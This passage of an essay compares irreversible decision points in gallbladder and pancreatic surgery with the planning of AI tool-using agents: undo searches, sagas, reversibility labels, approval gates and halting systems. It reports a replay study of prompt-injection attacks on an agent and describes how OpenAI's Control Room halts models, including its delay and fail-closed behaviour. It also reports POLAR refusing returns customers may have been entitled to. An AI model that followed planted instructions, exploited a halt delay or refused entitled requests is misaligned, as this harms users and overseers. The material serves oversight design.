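Partial removal has drawbacks even when it works. Brunt and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison in which the cystic duct leaked in 13 per cent of patients after partial removal and 2 per cent after full removal through an open incision. Suppose a surgeon considers a bile duct injury as bad as 20 such leaks. Partial removal causes 11 extra leaks per 100 patients, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 0.55 duct injuries per 100. The average risk of injury is about 0.3 per cent, so doing it on every patient would be a mistake. If the risk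 of continuing without the view is 2 or 3 per cent, partial removal is clearly better. Nobody has measured that risk well, and the calculation leaves out other harms, such as stones that form again in the remnant.

Fallback procedures can also go wrong. In the Indonesian study, surgeons failed to obtain the view in 19 patients and first tried to free the gallbladder from the top down, working towards the ducts instead of starting beside them. They completed five operations this way and 12 as partial removals. In the other two, bleeding that began during these attempts forced a change to open surgery. Brunt and colleagues mention a series of eight devastating injuries to ducts and blood vessels, all following a change to open surgery and a top-down dissection of a badly inflamed gallbladder.

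### Checking the artery before cutting the pancreas

For some operations, surgeons have moved the check to an earlier stage. A surgeon who removes a cancer in the head of the pancreas also takes out part of the intestine and bile duct, then reconnects what remains. The superior mesenteric artery, which supplies most of the small intestine, runs close behind the pancreas. Whether the surgeon can remove the whole tumour depends largely on whether it has grown into this artery, and scans before the operation don't always make this clear.

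In a standard pancreaticoduodenectomy, the surgeon cuts through the neck of the pancreas before dissecting around the superior mesenteric artery. If the tumour then turns out to involve the artery, it is too late to close the patient up and choose another treatment. The surgeon has to leave cancer behind or remove a section of the artery, which is much more dangerous. *Total laparoscopic pancreaticoduodenectomy with left posterior superior mesenteric artery first-approach* calls cutting the pancreatic neck or the bile duct "the point of no return".

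In the artery-first approach, the surgeon exposes the artery near the start, before dividing any major structure. According to *Surgical Treatment of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, if the tumour adheres to the artery, the surgeon either stops or plans to remove and reconstruct part of the artery. *Hind Right Approach Pancreaticoduodenectomy* notes that looking early also lets the surgeon find unusual arteries to the liver before cutting near them.

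Surgeons also hoped the approach would improve the operation itself. *History of pancreatic surgery in Japan* credits Nakao, a surgeon in Nagoya, with the first such operation in 1983, and mentions a later comparison in which patients who had it lived longer than matched patients who did not. A meta-analysis cited in *Surgical Treatment of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* found 38 per cent lower odds of complications and about 265 millilitres less blood loss.

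A randomised trial at several Japanese hospitals has not confirmed these benefits. It compared the standard operation with the mesenteric approach, one of the artery-first routes. BJS Academy's *Mesenteric versus conventional approach during pancreatoduodenectomy for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (2026) reports almost the same survival in both groups among some 360 patients followed for a median of 39 months (hazard ratio 1.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.37). 2 Minute Medicine adds that surgeons removed the whole tumour about equally often in both groups and complications were similar, but patients lost more blood with the mesenteric approach. On these outcomes the trial deserves more weight than the matched comparison, although other artery-first routes could perform differently.

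But overall survival is a poor test of the early check. If the artery were involved in 5 per cent of patients, that would be 9 people in a group of 180. Sparing them a futile operation could matter a great deal to them but hardly change the group's average survival. A better test would count how often surgeons in each group discovered an involved artery after they had cut the pancreas. The case for checking first is strongest where scans leave real doubt about the artery, and weak for using the approach on every patient.

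### When surgeons slow down

Experienced surgeons do much of an operation almost automatically. Carol-Anne Moulton, a Toronto surgeon, has used interviews and observation to study how they switch to deliberate attention. She and her colleagues distinguished planned slowdowns from those prompted by something unexpected. A surgeon who has confidently identified the wrong duct may notice nothing unexpected. The pause before clipping is useful because it is planned, so it happens even when the surgeon has no doubts.

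Many surgeons still leave out the formal pause. In their Jordanian study, *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, Addasi, Al-Sabe’ and colleagues (2025) recorded a pause in all 15 operations by supervised trainees, but in only 80 of the 135 by consultants. They describe the pause as a way of forcing surgeons to shift from fast, intuitive thinking to slow analysis.

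In all 47 operations in that study without a recorded view, the surgeons still removed the whole gallbladder, and no patient had a bile duct injury. This is weak evidence that continuing was safe, because even if the risk were 3 per cent, ten times the usual figure, a series of 47 operations would have no injuries about a quarter of the time. Some of the surgeons may also have had an adequate view and not recorded it. But a surgeon who continues without the view and sees no harm has less reason to stop next time, much like a crew that has landed safely from an unstable approach.

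A pause may achieve little if the surgeon only looks again at a view that already seems right. The guideline recommends that surgeons confirm the view in their own minds, but the misread X-rays in Way's series show how unreliable that can be. Checking the three conditions one by one probably helps, because the surgeon may find that a gap is missing or that there is a third structure. A second person may help more. Kumar and colleagues accepted the view only after a pause and a discussion with another surgeon. When the first attempt failed, they paused, improved the exposure and tried once more before switching to a fallback procedure. Their study had 41 patients and no comparison group, so it shows that the routine is practical but not that it prevents injuries.

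Many hospitals do not have a second surgeon to spare for every gallbladder operation. The guideline panel made no recommendation on having two surgeons throughout the procedure, but suggested that surgeons readily call a colleague when the anatomy is unclear.

### Image recognition before the cut

Software could provide a second opinion in every operation. Some programs colour the camera picture to show where dissection is safe and where it is dangerous. Dayan and colleagues describe one that Madani and colleagues developed and Laplante and colleagues later validated. It does not judge the critical view, but it could help earlier, during dissection, when a check before clipping offers no protection.

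Other programs judge the view itself. The one that Dayan and colleagues tested, made by the company Theator, decides separately whether each of the three conditions is met and accepts the view only if all of them are. They ran it on the 279 Israeli videos and compared its results with the experts' majority opinion:

| | Experts: view obtained (207) | Experts: view not obtained (72) |
|---|---|---|
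| Surgeon's notes record the view | 199 | 59 |
| Surgeon's notes deny it or don't mention it | 8 | 13 |
| Program accepts the view | 144 | 10 |
| Program rejects the view | 63 | 62 |

The notes and the program each agreed with the experts in 206 operations, but they made different kinds of errors. If surgeons had relied on the notes to decide whether to cut, nearly all the errors would have been going ahead when they should have stopped, whereas with the program most would have been stopping when they could have gone ahead. The program correctly rejected 62 of the 72 operations without the view, but it also rejected 63 that the experts accepted, so about half of its 125 rejections were false alarms.

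Whether that is acceptable depends on how the surgeon must respond to an alarm. If the surgeon only has to look more closely or dissect a little more, a false alarm takes up a minute or two. If the surgeon has to switch to partial removal or open surgery, 63 patients would have had one of these unnecessarily. Surgeons might also start to ignore an alarm that goes off falsely in three of every ten good views. With this error rate, the program seems better suited to prompting another look or a colleague's opinion.

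The experts' opinion is an uncertain standard, since all three agreed in only 75 per cent of the operations. The program did worst on the third condition, the number of structures entering the gallbladder, where it matched the majority opinion in 71 per cent of cases, compared with about 90 per cent for each of the other two. Dayan and colleagues think this may be because the program marks the view as missing if the surgeon continues dissecting after cutting one of the structures. A program that assessed the view before the surgeon cut any of them would not have this problem.

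The Israeli test took place after the operations, but Dayan and colleagues also describe a live test by Petracchi and colleagues, in which a program agreed with experts in all 40 operations. These were planned operations, which are usually easier than emergencies, and with so few the true rate of disagreement could still be about 7 per cent. In an international competition organised by the surgical society SAGES, 13 teams worked with 1,000 expert-labelled videos, and performance improved by up to 17 per cent. Theator had the best overall results.

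Feedback after an operation may change what surgeons do in the next one. At the hospital where Dayan works, the share of operations with the view rose from 39 to 69 per cent within three months of a programme that used the same software. The programme had no comparison group, and the surgeons may have improved partly because they knew someone was watching.

These tests measured agreement with experts or how often surgeons achieved the view, not injuries. Showing that a program prevents injuries would require tens of thousands of patients, as it would for the view itself. Hospitals that already record and analyse every gallbladder operation could reach that number more easily than a conventional trial could, and their recordings would also show what the surgeon could see before cutting.

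## Ways to find the point of no return in an AI agent's plan

A tool-using agent is a program in which a language model does a task by calling other software, for example to edit files, book flights or send messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) limits the term to systems that carry out multi-step plans with visible effects outside the model, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions.

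Many agents write out a plan before they act, so a person or another program can check it for the point of no return. But nobody has tested the agent's tools as thoroughly as a manufacturer tests an aircraft before publishing its V1 decision speed. The checker therefore has to use the tools' descriptions, past runs or experiments to work out what each step changes and whether the agent could undo it.

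### A definition and a backward search

An agent can stop at the boundary between any two steps of its plan. The plan's point of no return is the last boundary from which some allowed sequence of actions still leads back to an acceptable state. An action is allowed if the agent has the permission, money and time to take it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a talk for its customers:

| Step | Way back afterwards |
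|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a room | Cancel free of charge |
| 2. Order £300 of food | Cancel for a £60 fee |
| 3. Email 200 invitations | None, though the agent can send a correction |
| 4. Ask the speaker to confirm the date | None needed |
| 5. Add the talk to the staff calendar | Delete the entry |

The company would accept losing up to £100 but does not want to withdraw an invitation. The agent can still cancel everything for £60 after step 2, but it has no acceptable way back after step 3, when it sends the invitations. The point of no return is therefore the boundary between steps 2 and 3, and step 3 is the pivot step. If the company would accept a correction email, the agent could call off the talk at any boundary. If it would accept a loss of only £50, the point of no return would come before the food order. The result depends on what the company counts as acceptable, much as the navigator's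 depends on what counts as endurance.

A program can find the point by working backwards:

1. List the states that people would accept if the agent called off the task.
2. Add every state from which one allowed action leads to a state already on the list. If the action could turn out in several ways, all the results must be on the list.
3. Repeat until no new states turn up.
4. Compare the list with the state at each boundary of the plan. The last boundary whose state is on the list is the point of no return.

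In the example, the list starts with "nothing booked, at most £100 lost". "Room reserved" joins it because the agent can cancel the room, and "room reserved, food ordered" joins next. No state in which the invitations have been sent ever joins the list. If the venue might refuse a cancellation, "room reserved" would not join either, and the agent would pass the point of no return with its first step.

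The same search finds dead ends if the list also includes the states in which the task has succeeded. If a state is still missing from the list when the search ends, the agent can neither get back from it nor be sure of finishing, like a car in the dilemma zone. The agent is in such a state if it has sent the invitations and the speaker then turns out to be busy.

A state can also drop off the list and return. For example, an agent that moves money between two of the company's accounts may be unable to recall it in transit but able to send it back once it arrives. The plan then has a stretch in the middle when the transfer can't be undone, so both the start and the end of that stretch need to be marked.

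*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) deals with the related problem of avoiding failure. It defines a state as unsafe if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) can guarantee that the system avoids failure from there. A standard method called value iteration gives unsafe states the value 1 and safe states 0, and an agent stays safe by choosing actions that keep the value at 0. However, an agent can avoid failure without ever backing out of its plan. For example, it might keep a room reserved indefinitely instead of cancelling the reservation.

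The description of a state has to include the time. If the caterer accepts cancellations until noon on Friday and the agent is still waiting for the speaker at one o'clock, it can no longer cancel the catering, even though it has taken no further action.

### Why searching for an undo is expensive

The backward search is easy for five steps and a few states. But every yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, and 30 facts give more than a billion. Searching directly for an undo sequence has the same problem, because 20 possible actions give about 10 trillion sequences of ten steps.

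Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) note in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* that deciding whether any plan reaches a goal in STRIPS, a simple formal language for planning, is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. With a suitable limit on the plan's length, the problem becomes NP-complete. A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

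Finding an undo sequence of limited length is also NP-complete if the same sequence has to work in every state where the action is possible. A program then needs to test only one starting state, because any sequence that depends on facts outside the action's preconditions would fail in some other state. If the sequence only has to work in a restricted set of those states, this shortcut no longer applies, and the problem can become harder.

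A single undo action may not work for every starting state. For example, if a command turns a lamp off and works only when the lamp is on, turning the lamp on again undoes it. But if a command turns the lamp on whether or not it was already on, the agent cannot tell afterwards which state to restore unless it recorded the state beforehand.

These results concern the worst case, but an agent's plan may be short and its undo obvious. Checking a proposed undo is also much easier than finding one if the description of the tools is correct, so most practical methods start with undo actions that somebody has already written down. An action without an undo does not always mark the point of no return, because it may still lead to an acceptable state. Examples are deleting a temporary file that nobody needs and cutting the correct duct in gallbladder surgery.

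### Sagas and the pivot step

Database designers tackled a version of the problem in the 1980s. A database usually runs a transaction as a single unit and locks the records involved until it finishes, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into shorter transactions, T1 to Tn, and giving each one except the last a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The database then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

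T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Compensation has to allow for what other people have done in the meantime. In an airline example, Garcia-Molina and Salem cancel a reservation by subtracting one from the current total. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, the saga adds one and another customer adds one more. Subtracting one leaves 101, whereas restoring the old total of 100 would lose the other customer's booking.

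*A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) describes a model in which steps may be either "compensatable" or "retriable". If a retriable step fails, the system repeats it until it succeeds. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software developers, puts a pivot between the two kinds of step. If a step fails before the pivot, the system can compensate for the completed steps, but after the pivot it has to finish the remaining ones. The pivot may be irreversible, but it can also be the last compensatable step or the first retriable one.

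In the plan for the talk, the agent checks with the speaker only after the pivot. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the speaker is busy, one run in five ends with 200 people invited to a talk that cannot go ahead. If the agent checks just before sending the invitations, each of those runs costs £60 instead. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends taking irreversible steps only after all the critical checks have succeeded.

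If the agent asks the speaker before booking anything, it has no bookings to cancel if the speaker refuses. But the speaker may accept another engagement while the agent is arranging the room and food. The agent may therefore need to check early, to avoid compensation, and again later, when the information is more up to date. Some checks can't be made before the pivot. For example, the agent may find out that an email address no longer works only when it sends the invitation.

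The steps after the pivot also have to be safe to repeat. Adding the talk to the calendar meets this requirement if a second attempt replaces the first entry instead of creating another. Language models make this harder, because an agent that restarts may word its request slightly differently. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) cites this variation in wording as a reason why running a step again is unsafe. The receiving service may treat the reworded request as new and, for example, charge a customer twice.

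Several projects have adapted sagas for agents. *Janus* (2026) describes an engine that logs each change before acting on it, so that it can resume after a crash. The engine compensates for steps in dependency order, starting with those that no other step depends on. In the example, it would cancel the food before the room, because the caterer was due to deliver there. But *Janus* and similar systems cannot recall a sent email by restoring the agent's own records. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier systems and concludes that a local transaction or a replay log is not enough to control effects outside the system.

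*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* also proposes attaching each compensating action to the credential that authorises the original action, so that agents pass on the two together. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, instead defines compensating actions in the plan and assumes that the agent knows the whole workflow. When several agents hand work to one another, the agent that has to stop may not know how to undo what another did. The paper calls its proposal "highly contestable", since one could also leave compensation entirely to the workflow.

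Compensation can fail, and sometimes it is the wrong response even when it would work. If a travel system has booked three flights but finds the hotel full, Microsoft recommends letting the customer choose between another hotel and cancelling the flights. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* similarly argues that when a step is irreversible, the system can offer the user a decision but not a rollback. It makes sense to offer that decision before the pivot.

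### Labels declared in advance

A saga needs someone to classify each step. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose doing this once for each tool with a system of five levels called Reversibility Classes. Their registry, published in November 2026, covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. Sufi also reviewed a sample of the labels:

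| Level | What is possible afterwards | Tools in registry | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | Restore the previous state | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | Compensate at a limited, known cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | Recover only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | Neither restore nor compensate | 115 | 30 of 34 |

The suggested policy is to act freely at R0, act and notify the user at R1, ask or use an agreed budget at R2, ask every time at R3 and never act without a person's authorisation at R4. An unfamiliar tool counts as R4. A tool's level can depend on how it is used, so previewing a file edit can have a lower level than saving it.

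R1 has three conditions: someone has recorded the complete previous state, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A message that someone has already read does not meet the last condition, even if the agent deletes it.

Tool makers can already attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their levels for 481 tools. The result differed from their own label for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher level for 85 and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints gives R2, so tool makers cannot use them to state that the user can cancel an action for a fee.

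Suppose an agent asks for approval before using any tool rated R2 or higher. If it took its ratings from the hints, it would not ask about 20 tools that the registry rates R2 or higher, including ten that are R0 in the hints and R4 in the registry. It would also ask about 41 tools that the registry rates below R2. These differences do not show which rating is right, since the registry is itself a draft that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help.

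Sufi's review matched the draft in 75 of 148 ratings (51 per cent). The review is weak evidence of accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The figure may also understate agreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting the sample to match the registry's mix of tools would raise agreement to about 74 per cent.

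Most of the disagreement was about the middle levels. The reviewer agreed with 58 of 68 labels at R0 and R4 but only 17 of 80 at the levels between. This disagreement matters for finding a point of no return because a plan's abort modes come mainly from R1 and R2. For 30 of the 31 tools labelled R1, the reviewer chose a higher level. Some of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether a change still qualifies as R1 if the system automatically notifies other people.

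Waghmare and Sufi then applied the labels to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions to mislead the agent. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks. Their gate would have triggered a request for approval before all 29 actions, and a simple rule of requesting approval before every change would have caught 18.

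The extra 11 came from treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read data. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18, and it required approval 1,891 times in the 1,209 runs without an attack, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The five levels therefore made almost no difference here, although the result shows that an earlier step can make an apparently harmless one risky.

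Asking at every R2 step would also interrupt people often. Of 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval under the full gate. The study replayed recorded runs, so it cannot show whether people would have answered sensibly or how the agent would have continued. One question before the pivot might be more useful than several about steps the agent can still compensate for, but the replay did not test that.

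### Searching for a way back before each call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for an undo sequence each time an agent is about to change something. It uses a table in which a person has recorded how the available tools can reverse one another's effects, so it does not have to search every possible action. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in the entry.
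- An inverse that works only under a stated condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- Partial compensation scores w × (1 − L), where L is the share lost.
- An action that uses something up for good or sends something outside scores 0.

The sequence as a whole scores the same as its weakest step. If that score is below 0.80, POLAR refuses the call. The first three steps of the talk could score as follows:

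| Step | Calculation | Step's score | Score of the sequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a room | Exact inverse, w = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Order food | 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Email invitations | Sent outside | 0 | 0 |

POLAR would let the agent reserve the room but not order the food, even though the company would accept the £60 fee. The agent could also order the food if the threshold were 0.70, but it could not send the invitations at any threshold above 0.

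The food order scores 0.72 because the curator is 90 per cent confident in the undo and the fee is 20 per cent of the price. An undo without any loss would get the same score if the curator were only 72 per cent confident in it. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the first calls for a decision about money and the second calls for someone to check whether the undo works.

Using the weakest step's score is a good way to catch an irreversible step, which an average could hide, but it ignores how losses add up. Ten steps that each score 0.81 would pass, even if cancelling each one lost the agent 10 per cent of its price. Kang and colleagues calculate a total loss, but POLAR uses it only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

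The tests of POLAR used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Six models were tested on each company's tasks, giving 18 settings with 150 attempted runs each. Average task reward rose with POLAR in 8 of the 18 settings: four for the airline, one for the retailer and three for the telecoms company. The largest gain was 0.18, for a small Llama model on airline tasks. The two models that scored highest without POLAR did worse with it in five of their six settings, and one of them fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks.

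Many of the refusals in retail concerned returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to. An irreversible action can be what the user wants, so refusing it is often the wrong response. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation, but their records were too inconsistent to show whether it worked better.

It is also unclear whether the search for an undo produced the gains. In a separate airline test, the researchers limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so the program refused almost every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full table. An agent that often makes mistakes may do better simply because something stops it from acting. Kang and colleagues point out that the score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm.

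POLAR also never runs the undo sequences it finds. It checks its table against the current state of the system, without fully simulating the state after the action. A reviewer can at least inspect the proposed sequence and see which step scored lowest, which is harder with another language model's verdict.

### Estimates learned from experience

Before tool-using agents became common, researchers tried to train systems to learn from data which actions could be reversed. Kang and colleagues trace this work to Eysenbach and colleagues, who in 2017 trained one policy to perform a task and another to return to the start. The second policy estimated its chance of getting back. When the estimate fell too low, the system abandoned the attempt while it could still return.

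In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model on pairs of observations to predict which came first. If the order is easy to guess, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If each state often follows the other, as with an open and a closed door, the agent can probably go back.

This method needs no table of undo actions, but it can classify an action as irreversible just because agents never undo it. If agents never withdraw the drafts they publish, publishing looks irreversible even where withdrawal is easy. The opposite error, classifying an irreversible action as reversible, is more dangerous. A mailbox looks the same before an agent sends an email and after it deletes the sent copy, so sending can look reversible even though the recipient still has the message.

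Also in 2021, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a system to estimate the risk of failure and hand control to a recovery policy when that risk became too high. That year, Fatemi and colleagues searched the intensive-care records of patients with sepsis for medical dead ends, which they defined as states from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They also tried to identify treatments likely to lead to those states. A follow-up in 2023 estimated the range of possible outcomes instead of only the average, to give more weight to the worst.

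Medical records show only the treatments that doctors gave, so a state may look like a dead end because no treatment could help or because nobody tried one that would have. Estimates based on these records are therefore better suited to warning doctors that a treatment may be dangerous than to deciding that a patient is beyond help.

The agent tools from 2026 rely more on written labels and rules. Kang and colleagues wrote their table by hand so people could inspect its assumptions. A learned estimate could still help with unfamiliar tools, for example by suggesting a label for someone to check.

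### When the user changes the task

Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes the request while the agent is working. This changes which states are acceptable, and so can move the point of no return behind the agent. They divide actions into four classes, which largely match those of the other systems:

| What is possible afterwards | *Revisable by Design* | Reversibility Classes | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
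| Nothing to undo | Idempotent | R0 | No entry |
| Restore the previous state | Reversible | R1 | Exact or conditional inverse |
| Compensate | Compensable | R2 | Partial compensation |
| Recover only with outside help | No separate class | R3 | No separate class |
| Neither restore nor compensate | Irreversible | R4 | Used up or sent outside |

The systems classify the same action differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders at R4, and POLAR gives it 0. In the example, whether the plan has a point of no return depends on which classification is used. Only the company can settle this, by deciding whether a correction would be good enough.

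Zhai and colleagues derive the Irreversibility Cost Principle, which covers earlier actions that conflict with a new request. Undoing an idempotent action adds no overhead, and undoing a reversible one adds only the overhead of its inverse. A compensable action adds overhead that no planning method can avoid, and after an irreversible action the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. The principle follows directly from the definitions of these four classes, so the difficult part is still deciding which class an action belongs to. But it does imply that a more capable model cannot make up for tools without an undo, so someone has to improve the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

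They also infer that if a share ρ of an agent's tools is idempotent or reversible, a run of n steps will include on average at least (1 − ρ) × n steps with an unavoidable loss. That does not follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally. If five of its ten tools are neither idempotent nor reversible, the formula gives at least 15 such steps in a run of 30, but the agent may need only one such step.

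When a request changes, Zhai and colleagues' program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for the steps after that point where possible, and makes a new plan from there. Zhai and colleagues prove that this minimises the combined cost of compensation and discarded work, provided that going further back never reduces that cost and that the agent cannot keep any step after the conflict. Because of the second assumption, the program may discard good work when a plan has independent branches. For example, changing a food order need not affect a taxi that the agent booked afterwards.

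In 1,008 simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the program discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 when the agent started again. The quality of the results was similar, at 3.07 out of 5 with the program and 3.17 with starting again, compared with 1.99 when the agent ignored the new request. Although it discarded fewer steps, the program used about 17 per cent more tokens, the units of text a model processes, than starting again did.

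In the example Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after nine steps. The program kept eight steps and compensated for one, so the change conflicted with only the last step. If a change conflicted with an early step, the program could keep far fewer.

### A documented undo that failed

All these methods depend on someone knowing what an undo restores. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files, each saved with a "commit". Their registry labels the commit tool R1 because a command called a soft reset can undo a commit by moving the project's history back one commit without changing the files.

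After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything that was measured. It failed when the agent committed during a pending merge, which is when someone has combined two lines of work but not yet saved the result. In both test projects, the reset then restored the files and the history but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If the agent committed again, Git would record an ordinary commit, and the history would not show that the project now included the other line of work.

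A saga system that used the soft reset as compensation would run it, get no error and continue. Reversibility Classes can account for the arguments in a call, but a commit command with the same arguments is restorable in one project and not in another. A backward search would also give the wrong answer if its description of the state left out the merge markers, because the states before the commit and after the reset would look identical. A learned estimate could reflect the difference only if its data recorded the markers and included enough attempts to undo a merge.

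Of these methods, POLAR suits the Git case best, though Kang and colleagues did not test it there. A curator could record the soft reset as an inverse that works only when no merge is pending, and its score during a merge would then be 0. But a label, like V1, is only a proxy for the true limit, so POLAR would approve the commit if the curator did not know about the exception and recorded an exact inverse.

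An agent using Git can test whether it can undo a commit before relying on the undo. It can copy the project, commit and reset in the copy, then compare everything with the original, including the merge markers. This works for files and databases that the agent can copy, but not for an email or a payment.

Waghmare and Sufi also found undos that worked at first and failed later. When another person had made a commit after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed that person's commit and left the agent's in place. Restoring a file from a saved copy erased later edits in all eight cases. A program that merged the changes kept the later edits in the four cases where they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and made no change in the four where they were on the same line. An abort mode can expire while the agent does nothing, as on the flight to Norfolk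 Island.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on software outside the agent's plan. After the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A single label for "close tab", such as reversible or irreversible, is therefore not enough. The comparison does not show that one browser is generally safer, because their settings differed.

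A more accurate label for the Git commit would be "restorable by soft reset if no merge was pending and nobody has committed since". The agent can check for a pending merge before it commits. It has to check for later commits just before the reset, because someone may have added one while it was working.

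## What a marked plan looks like and how agents behave at the marks

A marked plan gives each step's abort mode and the last moment it can be used. A reviewer also needs to know how long a stop takes, what evidence the agent must have before it continues, who decides, and which assumptions the mark depends on. The plan below is an invented example.

### A plan to move customer records

A firm asks an agent to move the records of 600,000 customers to a new computer system. The agent copies the records, switches the website and the billing program to the new system, emails all the customers about the change and, a month later, deletes the old copy. If something goes wrong, the firm is willing to send a correction to at most 10,000 customers.

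| Step | Abort mode | Last moment to order it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records | Delete the new copy | Start of step 2 | 35 seconds |
| 2. Switch website and billing | Switch both back and copy new orders to the old system | 15 seconds after the first email | 10 minutes |
| 3. Email the customers | Stop sending, send a correction and switch back | 15 seconds after the first email | 35 seconds to stop the emails |
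| 4. Delete the old copy | Cancel the deletion | 35 seconds before it starts | 35 seconds |

Before each step, somebody checks the evidence:

| Step | Evidence needed to begin | Who decides | The mark holds only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy | The old system has a recent backup | The agent | Nobody uses the new copy yet |
| 2. Switch | Record counts agree, and 1,000 sampled records match | Engineer on duty | New orders can be copied back |
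| 3. Email | 500 test emails arrive, and nobody reports an error within an hour | Customer service manager | The mail service sends at most 200 emails a second and stops when the agent does |
| 4. Delete | A month's billing has worked, and staff have restored a backup of the new system | Head of data | No record exists only in the old copy |

The pivot step is the email run, and the point of no return comes 15 seconds into it. By the deletion step, the firm can no longer call off the move, but it can still keep the old copy, which it may need to repair badly copied records. The deletion therefore needs its own check even though it comes after the pivot.

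### When halting is worse than finishing

The agent switches the website first and the billing program four minutes later. During those four minutes, new orders go into the new system while billing still reads the old one. Suppose customers place 20 orders a minute, somebody halts the agent after two minutes, and an engineer takes another 30 minutes to fix the problem. By then, 640 orders are missing from billing. If the agent had finished the switch, billing would have had only 80 orders to catch up on. Switching the website back immediately would have left about 40 to copy to the old system.

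The mark for this stretch should therefore read "finish or go back, but do not halt". An agent with doubts about the switch should raise them before starting it, just as a surgeon should pause before clipping the duct, not between clipping and cutting it.

A person or a safety system can still halt the agent after it has changed the website but before it has changed billing. The firm can protect itself by having an ordinary program make both changes and switch the website back if billing does not follow within five minutes. The program would finish the job or reverse it even if the agent had stopped responding.

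### How long a halt takes

At 200 emails a second, a halt that takes 35 seconds lets another 7,000 emails out. The firm can tolerate 10,000, so someone has to order the halt before the agent has sent more than 3,000, which is 15 seconds into the run. If N is the number of emails the firm can tolerate, r the sending rate and L the lead time, the last moment to order a halt is:

t = N/r − L

Even if the firm only wanted to spare the last few customers, it would have to give the order 35 seconds before the end of the 50-minute run. The result changes quickly with the sending rate:

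| Emails per second | Sent during a 35-second halt | Last moment to order it | Length of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 700 | 7 min 45 s after the first email | 8 h 20 min |
| 100 | 3,500 | 65 s after the first email | 1 h 40 min |
| 200 | 7,000 | 15 s after the first email | 50 min |
| 400 | 14,000 | 10 s before the first email | 25 min |

If the mail service runs faster than planned, a mark set as a number of seconds will come too late, much as an aircraft seems to have reached V1 too far down the runway during a slow takeoff at Munich in 2026.

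The 35-second figure is real, but it comes from a different setting, OpenAI's central system for stopping models in its own research. The system covers jobs such as training, evaluation and data processing, and OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) adds that OpenAI handles its public services separately, so the figure would not apply to a firm that had bought an agent from OpenAI.

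To stop a job, a monitor sends Control Room the job's identifier, and Control Room refuses permission the next time the job requests output from the model. The delay arises because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all the requests it covers fail by default. This is sensible for a research model that might be doing harm, but in the customer-records plan such a breakdown could halt the agent in the middle of the switch without anyone having decided to stop it.

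Stopping the model's output also may not stop what the model has started. An agent that sends 200 emails a second is probably handing lists to a mail service rather than composing each message. If it hands over the whole list at once, the service will keep sending after the agent has stopped, and the mark for step 3 is invalid. The firm would need either the mail service's cancel command, which has its own lead time, or an agent that has to request each small batch separately.

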